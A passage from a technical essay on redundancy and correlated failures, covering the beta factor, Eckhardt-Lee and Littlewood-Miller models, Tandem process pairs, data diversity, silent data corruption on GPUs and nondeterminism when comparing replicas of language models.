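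On the published evidence, the JetBlue incident was not a common-mode failure. The maintenance record quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* attributes the incident to one computer, and no investigator has reported that a second one failed. The recall still addressed a weakness that thousands of aircraft shared. If Airbus's explanation is right, a solar storm would raise the rate of particle strikes on every exposed computer at once. Two failures in the same hour would then be more likely than the average rates imply, even though no single particle hit both computers.

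An earlier A320 incident was a clear common-mode failure. Ashmore and colleagues report that an aircraft lost both its elevator and aileron computers when the air conditioning failed, because one component in that batch of computers could not withstand the required temperature range. Computers of another type, with a different processor and software, took over.

### The beta factor

Engineers often express the effect of shared causes as the beta factor, the fraction β of a unit's failures that come from causes shared with its redundant partner. Suppose each of two units fails on a task with probability q, and the pair fails only if both units do.

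Shared causes account for a probability of βq, and whenever one of them occurs, both units fail. Each unit's private causes account for the remaining (1 − β)q. These are independent, so both units fail from private causes with probability ((1 − β)q)². Adding the two gives

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The result is approximate because the sum counts twice the very rare tasks on which a shared cause and two private causes all occur. For q = 0.001, the formula gives:

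| β | Probability that both fail | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |
| 0.05 | 0.000051 | about 20 times |
| 0.8 | 0.0008 | 1.25 times |

In the second row, only one failure in twenty has a shared cause, but that reduces the gain from thousandfold to twentyfold. Nearly all of the 0.000051 comes from the first term, 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The private causes add less than 0.000001. With β = 0.8, a single unit fails only a quarter more often than the pair.

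A pair's improvement over a single unit can never exceed a factor of 1/β, however reliable the units are. If engineers make each unit ten times more reliable without changing β, the pair also becomes about ten times more reliable, but it is still only about 20 times better than one of the improved units. A third unit hardly helps if the shared causes disable all three. With β = 0.05, the probability that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)³, which is less than 2 percent below the figure for two. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the pair's failure probability by nearly 80 percent.

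The formula is only as accurate as the value of β, which has to come from experience with similar equipment. It also makes no distinction between tasks. That may be reasonable for a power surge, whose effect doesn't depend on what the computer is calculating, but a software fault affects only some inputs.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation figure could capture this and replaced it with a function of the input, θ(x). The per-input failure probability θ(x) is the proportion of all the programs developers might write to meet a given specification that would fail on input x. If a tenth of them mishandle 29 February, then θ(29 February) = 0.1. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors, while Littlewood and colleagues call it difficulty.

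Suppose two teams write their programs without ever communicating. The probability that both programs fail follows in three steps:

1. Fix an input x. Each program fails on it with probability θ(x). The teams worked separately, so for this particular input one failure doesn't affect the chance of the other. Both programs fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Average over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs in use. Writing E for this average, a single program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail together with probability E[θ²].
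3. The variance of θ, which measures how widely it varies between inputs, is Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²]. Multiplying out the square gives Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

Rearranging the last equation gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability calculated by assuming independence. The variance is never negative, so on average assuming independence gives either the right answer or one that is too optimistic. The answer is right only if θ has the same value for every input that can occur. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

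They illustrate the result with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.25. The probability is higher because the coins share the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

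For software the effect can be much larger, because failures tend to be concentrated on a few inputs. In each row of the next table, a single program fails on one input in a thousand:

| Failure probability on each input | Both fail | Improvement over one program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every input | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| 1 on 0.1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.001 | none |

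The second row shows where the correlation comes from. Before either program has failed, the second program's chance of failing on the next input is 0.001. If the first program fails on that input, the input must be one of the difficult 1 percent, and the second program's chance of failing on it is 0.1. The first failure is evidence that the shared input is difficult, not a cause of the second failure. The 0.1 is roughly analogous to the beta factor, but it comes from variation in difficulty between inputs, not from an event that affects both programs.

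Two copies of one deterministic program behave as in the third row. The program's failure probability on any given input is either 0 or 1, so squaring does not change it. The same reasoning applies to exact replicas of an AI model running on sound hardware. For sampled replicas, θ(x) is the chance that one run fails on input x, and can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Their random draws are separate, so the first step of the derivation holds for them by construction, whereas for human teams it is an idealisation.

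Littlewood and colleagues work through an invented case with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. Adding a second program therefore reduces the failure probability by only about a third.

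Eckhardt and Lee tried a milder distribution, in which no input defeats more than a tenth of the programs. They calculated that five programs with a majority vote would fail about a hundred times less often than one. If the programs failed independently, the improvement would be more than a hundred thousand times. They assumed this distribution because they had little data on real programs. Experiments with separately written programs, notably one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, have since confirmed that joint failures are more frequent than independence predicts.

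The theorem describes an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might produce, and a particular pair can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs might fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating θ(x) would require many separately written programs for the same task, which hardly any project can afford. The model explains why independence is a bad default assumption, but it doesn't give the failure probability of a particular system.

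### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's two teams draw on the same population of programs, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalised the model in 1989 to teams that must work differently, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Method A then has its own per-input failure probability θ_A(x), and method B has θ_B(x). For a fixed input, both programs fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

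P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, replaces the variance and measures whether inputs that are difficult for one method also tend to be difficult for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, if B does unusually well on the inputs that make A fail. The pair would then be more reliable than two independent programs. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* states in its abstract that using diverse methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure.

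A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describes negative covariance as unlikely in practice but treats Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case. The mathematics supports this in that, on average, a pair with one program from method A and one from method B fails together no more often than the worse of the two same-method pairs (A with A or B with B). But if B is a much poorer method, the mixed pair may fail together more often than two programs from A.

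How much the difference in methods helps depends on how many difficult inputs the methods share. Take the earlier example, in which each program fails with probability 0.1 on a difficult 1 percent of inputs, and assume that all inputs are equally common:

- If both methods find the same inputs difficult, both programs fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.
- If half of the inputs that are difficult for A are also difficult for B, the probability falls to 0.00005.
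- If only one in a hundred of them is difficult for B, it falls to 0.000001, the value for independent programs.
- If none of them is, the two programs never fail together.

If half of the difficult inputs are no longer shared, the probability of a joint failure therefore only halves. To fail together as rarely as independent methods would in this example, the two methods would have to differ on 99 percent of the inputs that either finds difficult.

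## Why identical software copies sometimes survive a bug

A program's behaviour often depends on more than the user's request. It may also depend on how much memory is free, which of two messages arrives first, or what another program did an hour earlier. If these conditions differ between two computers, the same code can fail on one and work on the other. The arithmetic in the previous section leaves these conditions out and treats a deterministic program as always failing or never failing on a given input, so two copies fail together.

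Tandem Computers, a rival of Stratus, built machines in which the software copies did run under different conditions. Its failure records from the 1980s and 1990s are some of the best evidence on how much this helps the copies survive a bug.

### Bugs that recur and bugs that vanish

Jim Gray worked at Tandem and had seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 of its systems. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), he explained that redundancy dealt very well with broken hardware. He estimated that these systems had suffered about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand caused a double failure or interrupted service. Administrative mistakes and software bugs caused most of the remaining failures.

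Even so, the software failed less often than its size suggested. Gray guessed that Tandem's 4 million lines of code contained several thousand bugs, yet by his figures software brought down a given system only about once in 50 years. He thought the reason lay in the kind of bug that survives testing:

- A Bohrbug makes the program fail every time it retries the operation. Gray named it after Niels Bohr's model of the atom, because it is solid and easy to find.
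- A Heisenbug usually vanishes on a retry. The name refers to Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since a programmer who looks for the bug may disturb the conditions that produce it.

Testers can reproduce Bohrbugs, so they tend to remove them before release. Gray conjectured that most bugs left in mature software are Heisenbugs. Heisenbugs typically involve a rare hardware condition, a resource that has run out, or a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two activities finishes first.

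He supported this with one experiment of his own. He examined the error logs of the spooler, the program that queues documents for printing, on several dozen systems. When one of the spooler's processes detected a fault, it stopped and a second process tried the operation again. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the second process.

Gray also cites a study of IBM's MVS operating system. About 90 percent of the faults in its system software had recovery routines, and the routines succeeded 76 percent of the time. He concludes that they made software failures about four times rarer. That is right for faults that had a routine, but the system survived only 68 percent of all faults (0.9 × 0.76), which makes failures about three times rarer.

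### How a process pair works

A process is a running program. A Tandem system had between two and sixteen processors, each with its own copy of the GUARDIAN operating system, and it ran every critical process as a pair:

1. The primary process does the work. As it goes along, it sends checkpoints, which are records of changes in its state, to a backup process on another processor.
2. If the system software detects an error from which it cannot recover, it halts its processor. The other processors notice because the halted one no longer sends its regular "I'm alive" messages.
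3. The backup takes over from the last checkpoint, usually within about 10 seconds. It runs the same code as the primary.
4. If the backup runs into the same problem, its processor halts as well. The design does not guarantee survival after such a double halt.

In a process pair, the backup only receives checkpoints while the primary is healthy. A Stratus partner board executes every instruction at the same moment as its twin. Gray judged lockstep process pairs useless against Heisenbugs, because both copies "will fail in exactly the same way". That judgement follows from how lockstep works, although his employer had a commercial interest in it.

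A checkpoint that copies the primary's memory exactly also copies any corruption to the backup. Tandem was moving to checkpoints that described logical changes instead, which made a bug in the primary less likely to corrupt the backup.

Gray preferred an even looser arrangement, in which the backup starts with no information about the interrupted work. He combined it with transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect either completely or not at all. After a failure, the system undoes the unfinished transactions and restarts them from the original requests.

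### What happened to 169 software failures

Ten years later, Lee and Iyer's *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (1995) measured how often process pairs survived software faults in the field. Tandem helped fund the work, and its engineers assisted with the data. Lee and Iyer used 200 reports of processor halts that seemed to come from operating system faults, collected over just more than four months in 1991.

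Tandem's analysts found a software fault behind 153 of the reports and suspected one behind another 26. The other 21 came mainly from hardware or operating mistakes. Because five failures each generated two reports, the 179 software reports described 174 failures. Lee and Iyer set aside four failures whose severity was unclear and one that occurred during a restart, which left 169.

In 138 of the 169, or 82 percent, only one processor halted and the rest of the system carried on. The reasons varied:

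| Why only one processor halted | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|
| The backup repeated the task without triggering the fault | 29% |
| The backup did not have to repeat the task | 20% |
| The error came to light only after the task had finished | about 4% |
| The fault halted a processor that was running a backup | 16% |
| Analysts had not found the cause | 19% |
| The report gave too little information | 12% |

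The first row contains Gray's Heisenbugs. In one case, a process requested a buffer, a block of memory for temporary data, when its busy processor had none left. Because of a bug, the memory manager reported success anyway. The process then used a meaningless address, and the processor halted. Lee and Iyer's best guess is that the backup made the same request on a processor that still had a free buffer. Other faults in this row depended on the exact timing of events, a race between processes, or a hardware error.

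The second row is less impressive as fault tolerance. An operator ran a monitoring program with a rarely used option, and a wrong constant in the program led to corruption of the operating system's data. The backups of the other processes took over without trouble because the monitoring program ran only on the halted processor, but the monitoring task itself was lost. Lee and Iyer call this kind of recovery a side benefit. Without these 28 cases, the figure becomes 110 of 141, or 78 percent.

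Late detection also helped backups survive. A faulty line of code sometimes copied one byte too many and overwrote a marker at the end of a buffer. The data transfer still finished correctly, and the primary sent its checkpoint. The memory manager later found the damaged marker and halted the primary's processor. The checkpoint did not include the marker, so the backup did not receive the damage, and it did not repeat the transfer because the transfer was already complete.

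The 22 failures in the fourth row halted processors that were running backup processes. Lee and Iyer attribute them to the complexity that process pairs had added to the operating system. Excluding these failures as well leaves 88 of 119, or 74 percent. The paper's summary figure is "about 75%".

The true proportion may be higher, because customers had less reason to report a failure that their system had survived. Experienced Tandem engineers believed that about 80 percent of software failures went unreported and that most of these halted only one processor. If the 169 reported failures represented about 845 in total, and 31 of those halted more than one processor, the system would have tolerated about 96 percent. This estimate is close to Gray's result for the spooler, but it is based on the engineers' impression.

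In 40 of the 169 cases, or 24 percent, the backup is known to have repeated the task and succeeded after a bug stopped the first copy. Even if every unexplained single halt belonged in this group, the share would be only about half. Much of the 82 percent therefore came from the system's ability to keep going after losing a task or a processor, not from a successful second attempt.

#### When both processors halted

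In the remaining 31 failures, more than one processor halted. Lee and Iyer traced 24 of these to a second halt on the processor running the failed primary's backup. The same fault stopped both processors in 17 cases, a different fault occurred during the takeover in four, and three were unclear. In only one of the 31 did two independent faults coincide by chance. So almost all the losses Lee and Iyer could explain were common-mode failures or failures of the takeover itself.

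About half of the multiple halts forced the operators to reload the whole system, usually because the two lost processors had controlled a set of disks that the others needed. Of the 18 system failures in the data, operators might have avoided 12, even with the bugs still in place, by keeping the process pairs that failed off the processors that ran the disk-controlling pairs.

### Identical code and identical execution

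According to Lee and Iyer, loose coupling between the processors was a major reason for the tolerance they measured. Each processor had its own memory contents and sequence of events, so the backup's execution differed from the primary's even though the code was the same. They add that a backup gives no such tolerance if it replicates the original execution.

The per-input failure probability θ(x) from the previous section can express this if we define it as the chance that an execution of request x fails, averaged over all the conditions a processor might be in. A Bohrbug has θ(x) = 1 on the requests that trigger it, while a Heisenbug has a value well below 1.

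Suppose a request fails only when the processor has run out of buffers, which happens 2 percent of the time. Two copies in lockstep have the same memory contents, so both fail with probability 0.02. If the two processors of a process pair run out of buffers independently, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The real figure for a process pair would probably lie between these values, since a busy day can exhaust the buffers on both processors.

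Lee and Iyer also concluded that three processes may not be better than two, because a fault that halts two processors may well halt a third. The beta factor limits the benefit of a third unit in the same way. Gray gave the same practical advice for a different reason. He expected operators' mistakes and other causes to bring down the system long before two processes failed together.

The copies still had the same bugs, and customers hit them at different places and times. The 153 reports with a known software cause came from only 100 distinct faults, and 110 of the reports, or 72 percent, described a fault that someone had already reported. Many customers had not installed the available corrections because they feared new problems. In Lee and Iyer's model of a typical system, eliminating these repeat failures would make software failures of the whole system about a third as frequent.

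#### How common are bugs that vanish?

Later researchers call a fault a Mandelbug if its activation or effects depend on the system's environment. In *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, Chillarege (2011) estimated that roughly 20 to 40 percent of bugs in the field are Mandelbugs, far fewer than Gray's spooler logs suggest. This estimate and Lee and Iyer's result can both be right, because Chillarege's figure is a share of bugs, while Lee and Iyer counted halts. But a designer should not assume that a retry will get past most bugs in an ordinary program.

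Engineers still use the technique for faults it suits. Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024), in *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, report that retrying, rebooting and switching to an identical replica all work in practice against Mandelbugs. Their examples are gateway servers from the communications company Avaya and a cluster of IBM application servers.

Whether a bug vanishes also depends on how different the second attempt is. In *Rx*, Qin, Tucek and colleagues tested this on four server programs with six bugs, two of which they had inserted. After a crash, their system returned the program to a recent checkpoint and ran it again under deliberately changed conditions. It might add spare space around each block of memory, fill new blocks with zeros, or change the order in which threads ran.

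Rerunning the programs from the checkpoint without changing the conditions never got past the five deterministic bugs. It got past the sixth, a race condition in the MySQL database, 40 percent of the time. When the conditions were changed, the programs survived all six. For example, a program that writes past the end of a block will do so on every run, but the extra bytes do no harm if they land in spare space. So a bug may behave as a Bohrbug when the conditions are nearly the same and as a Heisenbug when they differ more.

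Six bugs are too few to give a general success rate. In one of the six successes, the Apache web server survived only because the system discarded the request that had triggered the crash, much as some Tandem systems survived because nobody repeated the task.

### Running one program on re-expressed inputs

A designer can also change the input. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) presented a method that Knight and Paul Ammann had developed and called data diversity. It runs one program on several logically equivalent versions of the same input. For example, if a program needs only the relative positions of some points, it should give the same answer after all the points are rotated together. Small changes to sensor readings may also be acceptable, because the readings are already imprecise.

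The method relies on the shape of a program's failure regions, the sets of inputs on which it gives a wrong result. If a region is small or thin, a slight change to the input will probably move it outside. Ammann and Knight describe two ways to use this:

- In a retry block, the program runs once and an acceptance test checks the result. If the result fails the test, the program runs again on a re-expressed input, until a result passes or time runs out.
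- In an N-copy system, several copies of the program run in parallel on different re-expressions, and a voter compares their outputs.

Ammann and Knight tested only the retry block. The programs came from an earlier experiment and processed lists of radar points whose coordinates ranged from −40 to 40. To re-express an input, they moved every point a small fixed distance in a random direction. They calculated how much this would reduce the failures from each of seven known faults. In the table, 1.00 means no improvement and 0.00 means the failures disappeared.

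| Fault | One retry, distance 0.001 | One retry, distance 0.1 | Three retries, distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7.1 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 9.1 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

A single tiny change was enough for four of the faults. Two others needed larger changes and more attempts, and even those did not work for fault 6.2. The failure regions varied greatly in size. Ammann and Knight mapped a slice of one region with test points 0.2 units apart, but another was so small that they had to place the points a millionth of a unit apart.

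Extra retries also helped less than independent retries would have. If each retry on fault 6.2 failed independently with probability 0.87, three in a row would fail with probability 0.87³ = 0.66, but the table gives 0.75. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, some inputs are more likely to cause failures than others. An input that still fails after one retry probably lies deep inside the failure region, where the next retry is likely to fail too.

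These results cover seven faults in one small application, and the calculation assumed a perfect acceptance test. In an N-copy system, a voter would replace the test, but copies can disagree even when each answers its own input correctly. This can happen when an input lies close to a boundary where the correct answer changes, because two acceptable re-expressions of that input may have different correct answers. Rewording a question for a language model is a similar re-expression, with the added difficulty of deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing.

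### Wrong answers that look normal

Process pairs depend on detecting failures. Gray wanted every process to be "fail-fast", meaning that it checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stops as soon as it finds an error. The backup can then take over before the damage spreads, but the checks find only violations of rules that a programmer thought to write down.

The bank program described earlier turns a deposit into a balance of −25,536 because it reserved too few bits. If no check forbids a negative balance, the primary writes the number to disk and includes it in the next checkpoint, so the backup receives the wrong balance too. Because no processor halts, the backup never retries the deposit, and any difference in its conditions can't prevent the error.

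Lee and Iyer counted only faults that halted a processor, so a fault that corrupted a database without a halt would not appear among their 169 failures. The 75 percent figure is therefore a share of crashes and does not measure how many wrong answers process pairs prevent. The experiments with changed conditions have the same limit. Qin and colleagues state that their system cannot avoid failures that its sensors do not detect, and most of the bugs they tested crashed the program with a memory error.

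A language model does not crash when it gives a fluent but false answer, so a backup copy that starts only when the first one stops would not take over.

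## Exact copies of an AI model and hardware faults

A comparator can catch a wrong answer even when nothing crashes. Suppose an operator runs two exact replicas of a model on separate machines and releases an answer only if the two outputs match bit for bit. If one machine miscalculates, the outputs will almost certainly differ.

Most hardware faults don't require a second replica. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) sort the outcomes of a fault into four groups: the output is unaffected, protective circuits correct the fault, they detect it but can't correct it, or the hardware delivers a wrong result without warning. The comparator is most useful for the last group.

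### Silent data corruption

Engineers call such an unannounced wrong result silent data corruption. Google's *Silent Data Corruption*, a help page for customers, gives the example of a processor that calculates 1 + 1 = 3. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a real case in which a file-size calculation wrongly returned 0. The software treated the file as empty and skipped it, and files went missing from a database. Meta (2025) attributes these errors largely to defects in the silicon, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

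Large AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications and additions at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google makes its own, called TPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Some gave wrong results only in certain operations, or only when the numbers fell within a certain range. Error counts from the memory's error-correcting code were unrelated to the wrong results, and temperatures and clock speeds looked normal. Testing before the GPUs entered service found only a quarter of the faults, while 40 percent appeared after about a year, which suggests wear.

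In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) could reproduce every incident they detected at ByteDance on the GPU where it had occurred, though not on every attempt. The typical fault there therefore came from a defective chip rather than from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a healthy one. On one defective GPU they trained a small model 50 times under identical settings, and only one run went visibly wrong. Repeating a calculation on the same chip will often expose such an intermittent fault. But one GPU in the study got every high-precision matrix multiplication wrong, and a chip like that could produce the same error again, so it is safer to repeat the calculation on separate hardware.

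### How often it happens

The best figures come from training, where thousands of accelerators work on one model for weeks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Tung and colleagues attribute 1.4 percent of them, or about six, to silent corruption. With about 16,000 GPUs running, that is about one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

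A later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical problems, 5.5 percent of all its interruptions, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. A few bad machines can apparently cause most of these interruptions, so an average rate is a poor guide to how any particular machine will behave. For computers in general, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage, attributes to Meta a figure of about one affected machine in 1,000.

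Counting interruptions is a poor way to measure silent errors, because a truly silent error doesn't interrupt training. Lei and colleagues instead looked for corruption by checking selected calculations while training ran. In 35 million GPU-hours they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every 220 years for a single GPU. This rate is probably an underestimate, because the system checked only some of the calculations and other checks later found one more faulty GPU.

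When training its Gemini models, Google repeats calculations that look suspicious. *Gemini* (2023), the first report on these models, said that silent corruption could affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a rate per training step, which is one round of adjustments to the model's weights. The system replayed about 0.25 percent of steps because their measurements looked odd, and 6 percent of those replays revealed hardware corruption. Corruption was therefore detected in about 0.015 percent of all steps, or one in 6,700.

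Each step ran on at least two groups of 8,960 chips, so if one chip was at fault each time, the rate per chip was much lower, at most about one detected corruption per 120 million chip-steps. Corruption that left the measurements looking normal would not have triggered a replay, so it isn't in the count.

None of these figures comes from inference, the everyday work of answering users. If inference GPUs failed at ByteDance's rate and each answer took ten seconds of one GPU's time (an invented figure), there would be roughly one incident per 700 million answers. A defective GPU might spoil many answers before anyone removed it, so there could be far more wrong answers than incidents.

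### What a flipped bit does to an answer

The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format stores a number as one sign bit, five exponent bits that set its scale, and ten bits for its digits. If the number is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it to about 0.5005, which hardly matters among billions of other numbers, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

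In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 13 sets of questions. The table gives the three models' average accuracy on four of these sets, with and without a flip in the calculation of the answer's first token.

| Test | No fault | One flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.3% | 73.4% |
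| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.2% | 60.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 38.5% |

Most bit flips did no harm. A model's calculation passes through a stack of layers, and the later layers tend to bring a disturbed value back into its normal range. Flips in the last three or four layers did more damage because few layers remained to correct them. Flipping the top exponent bit did by far the most damage. When Huang and colleagues flipped it in Microsoft's Phi model, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84 to 63 percent, where guessing would score about 50. Flips also sometimes made the DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese.

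The first column matters more for judging the value of a second replica. Without any faults, the models got 23.7 percent of the science questions wrong. Corrupting every answer added only 2.9 percentage points. These are small, older models, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but real hardware also corrupts only a tiny fraction of answers.

Assuming that faults flip only single bits is also a simplification. Tung and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. About half of the corrupted values became zero, as in Meta's missing files. Of the values that changed in other ways, fewer than 40 percent differed by a single bit. Software commonly checks for infinite or "not a number" values, but only 1 percent of all corrupted values became either, so such checks would miss nearly all the errors. It is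 unclear how these more realistic errors would change the accuracies in the table.

Huang and colleagues also tried duplicating a small part of the computation. The model calculated the first token of its answer twice and started again if the two tokens differed. This caught 82 percent of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by only 3.4 percent. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored results of processing the question. Both calculations used those results, so they produced the same wrong token, just as two lockstep processor cores agree when they read the same corrupted memory. Two full replicas on separate machines would each have processed the question and stored their own results.

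Even full replicas can't undo a hardware fault that occurred during training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, a 2025 study of real faulty machines, found that a model's weights could drift from their proper values while the loss, the usual measure of training progress, looked much the same. Every replica then has the same altered weights, so a random hardware fault in one chip becomes a design fault in all of them.

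### Why two sound copies can disagree

The comparator relies on sound replicas always producing the same bits. Even at temperature zero, when a model makes no random draws, sound replicas can produce different text, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits, but a language model does so many additions that their order can still slightly change the result. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

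*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, points out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. It argues that the popular explanation for the changing order, that a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) also found identical bits when each of 44 test calculations was repeated on one GPU, but it warns against assuming the same of other hardware.

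The culprit, according to Thinking Machines Lab, is the server's load:

1. A server groups the requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together.
2. The programs that run on the GPU, called kernels, choose the fastest way to divide up the work for a batch of that size.
3. A different division adds the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

The answer a user gets can depend on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between their requests.

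In one test, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

The researchers then rewrote the kernels to be batch-invariant, meaning that the kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the new kernels. Improving one of the kernels cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60 percent longer than with the ordinary software, though the researchers had made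 little effort to optimise the code.

Later work has addressed the slowdown these kernels cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on them in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that batch-invariant kernels slow down all the work on a server, including requests that don't need identical outputs. Turning off batching would also make outputs identical, but they say it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

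#### False alarms

A comparator on ordinary servers would be nearly useless. In the Feynman experiment, no text made up more than 7.8 percent of the runs, so two runs picked at random would differ at least 92 percent of the time. The comparator would raise an alarm on each of those requests even with nothing wrong in the hardware. Real corruption affects perhaps one answer in many millions, so practically every alarm would be false. The differences wouldn't mean much either, since Queens is in New York City and both versions of Feynman's birthplace are right. Stratus's engineers had the same problem with bits that could harmlessly be 0 or 1, and had to ban them.

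The operator could instead ignore small numerical differences, but some faults cause only small errors. One of Zheng and colleagues' defective GPUs was typically off by less than a thousandth. A tolerance wide enough to prevent the false alarms might well miss errors that small.

Exact replicas need matching hardware and software as well as batch-invariant kernels. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU model or software version may produce results that differ at the bit level. Similarly, a revised chip could put a Stratus board out of lockstep.

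### Comparing replicas at ByteDance

ByteDance routinely makes its training deterministic by fixing the random choices, the kernels and the order in which machines combine their results. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01 percent, probably because engineers can set the batch sizes of a training job, unlike those of a public server. Without this control, comparing results would not reliably reveal a defective GPU. Running the same job on 128 GPUs instead of 64 changed the results more than putting a defective GPU among the 64 did.

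If training behaves strangely, their system compares replicas:

1. It reloads a recent saved state and divides the cluster into two halves, which process the same training data.
2. Each half calculates short digital fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. On sound hardware the fingerprints match exactly.
3. If they differ and there is no majority to show which half is wrong, a third replica on spare machines settles the matter.
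4. Engineers remove the suspect machines and restart the job, usually within an hour. They find the defective GPU afterwards by comparing the calculations layer by layer.

The system had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues wrote. In a test, it detected every confirmed case, while the standard hardware diagnostics detected 30 percent. The test could not include defective GPUs that every method had missed, so the true detection rate may be lower.

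Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one replica is healthy and that faulty replicas won't all produce the same wrong fingerprint. This assumption is reasonable for parts that wear out separately, but it would fail if the GPU's design contained a mistake, as the Pentium's did.

The comparison runs only after a fault is suspected. According to Tung and colleagues, constant duplication takes twice the computing, or three times if the system has to correct errors as well as detect them. Lei and colleagues' system monitors continuously but keeps its overhead to 0.86 percent by sampling and by checking calculations that training repeats anyway. Doubling the computing for every answer to catch faults this rare would make sense only where a single corrupted answer could do great harm.

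Bitwise comparison can occasionally expose a software bug too. Lei and colleagues' system once raised an alarm when a repeated calculation didn't match the first, because the training software had read invalid data and written outside its own block of memory. The bug's effects varied between executions, like those of the bugs that Tandem's process pairs survived.

### The margin against the model's own errors

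Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, considered duplicated networks for safety equipment, such as a monitor that must switch off a machine within 10 microseconds. Their test networks read handwritten digits. They showed a network the same image 10,000 times and got the same result each time. They did not test two identical networks side by side, because they expected the pair to disagree only when something like radiation caused a hardware fault.

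One digit-recognition network misread 42 of 10,000 test images, or 0.42 percent. It had no way to answer "don't know", so it gave a wrong digit for each of the 42. A second copy would have given the same wrong digits, and a comparator would have detected no mismatch.

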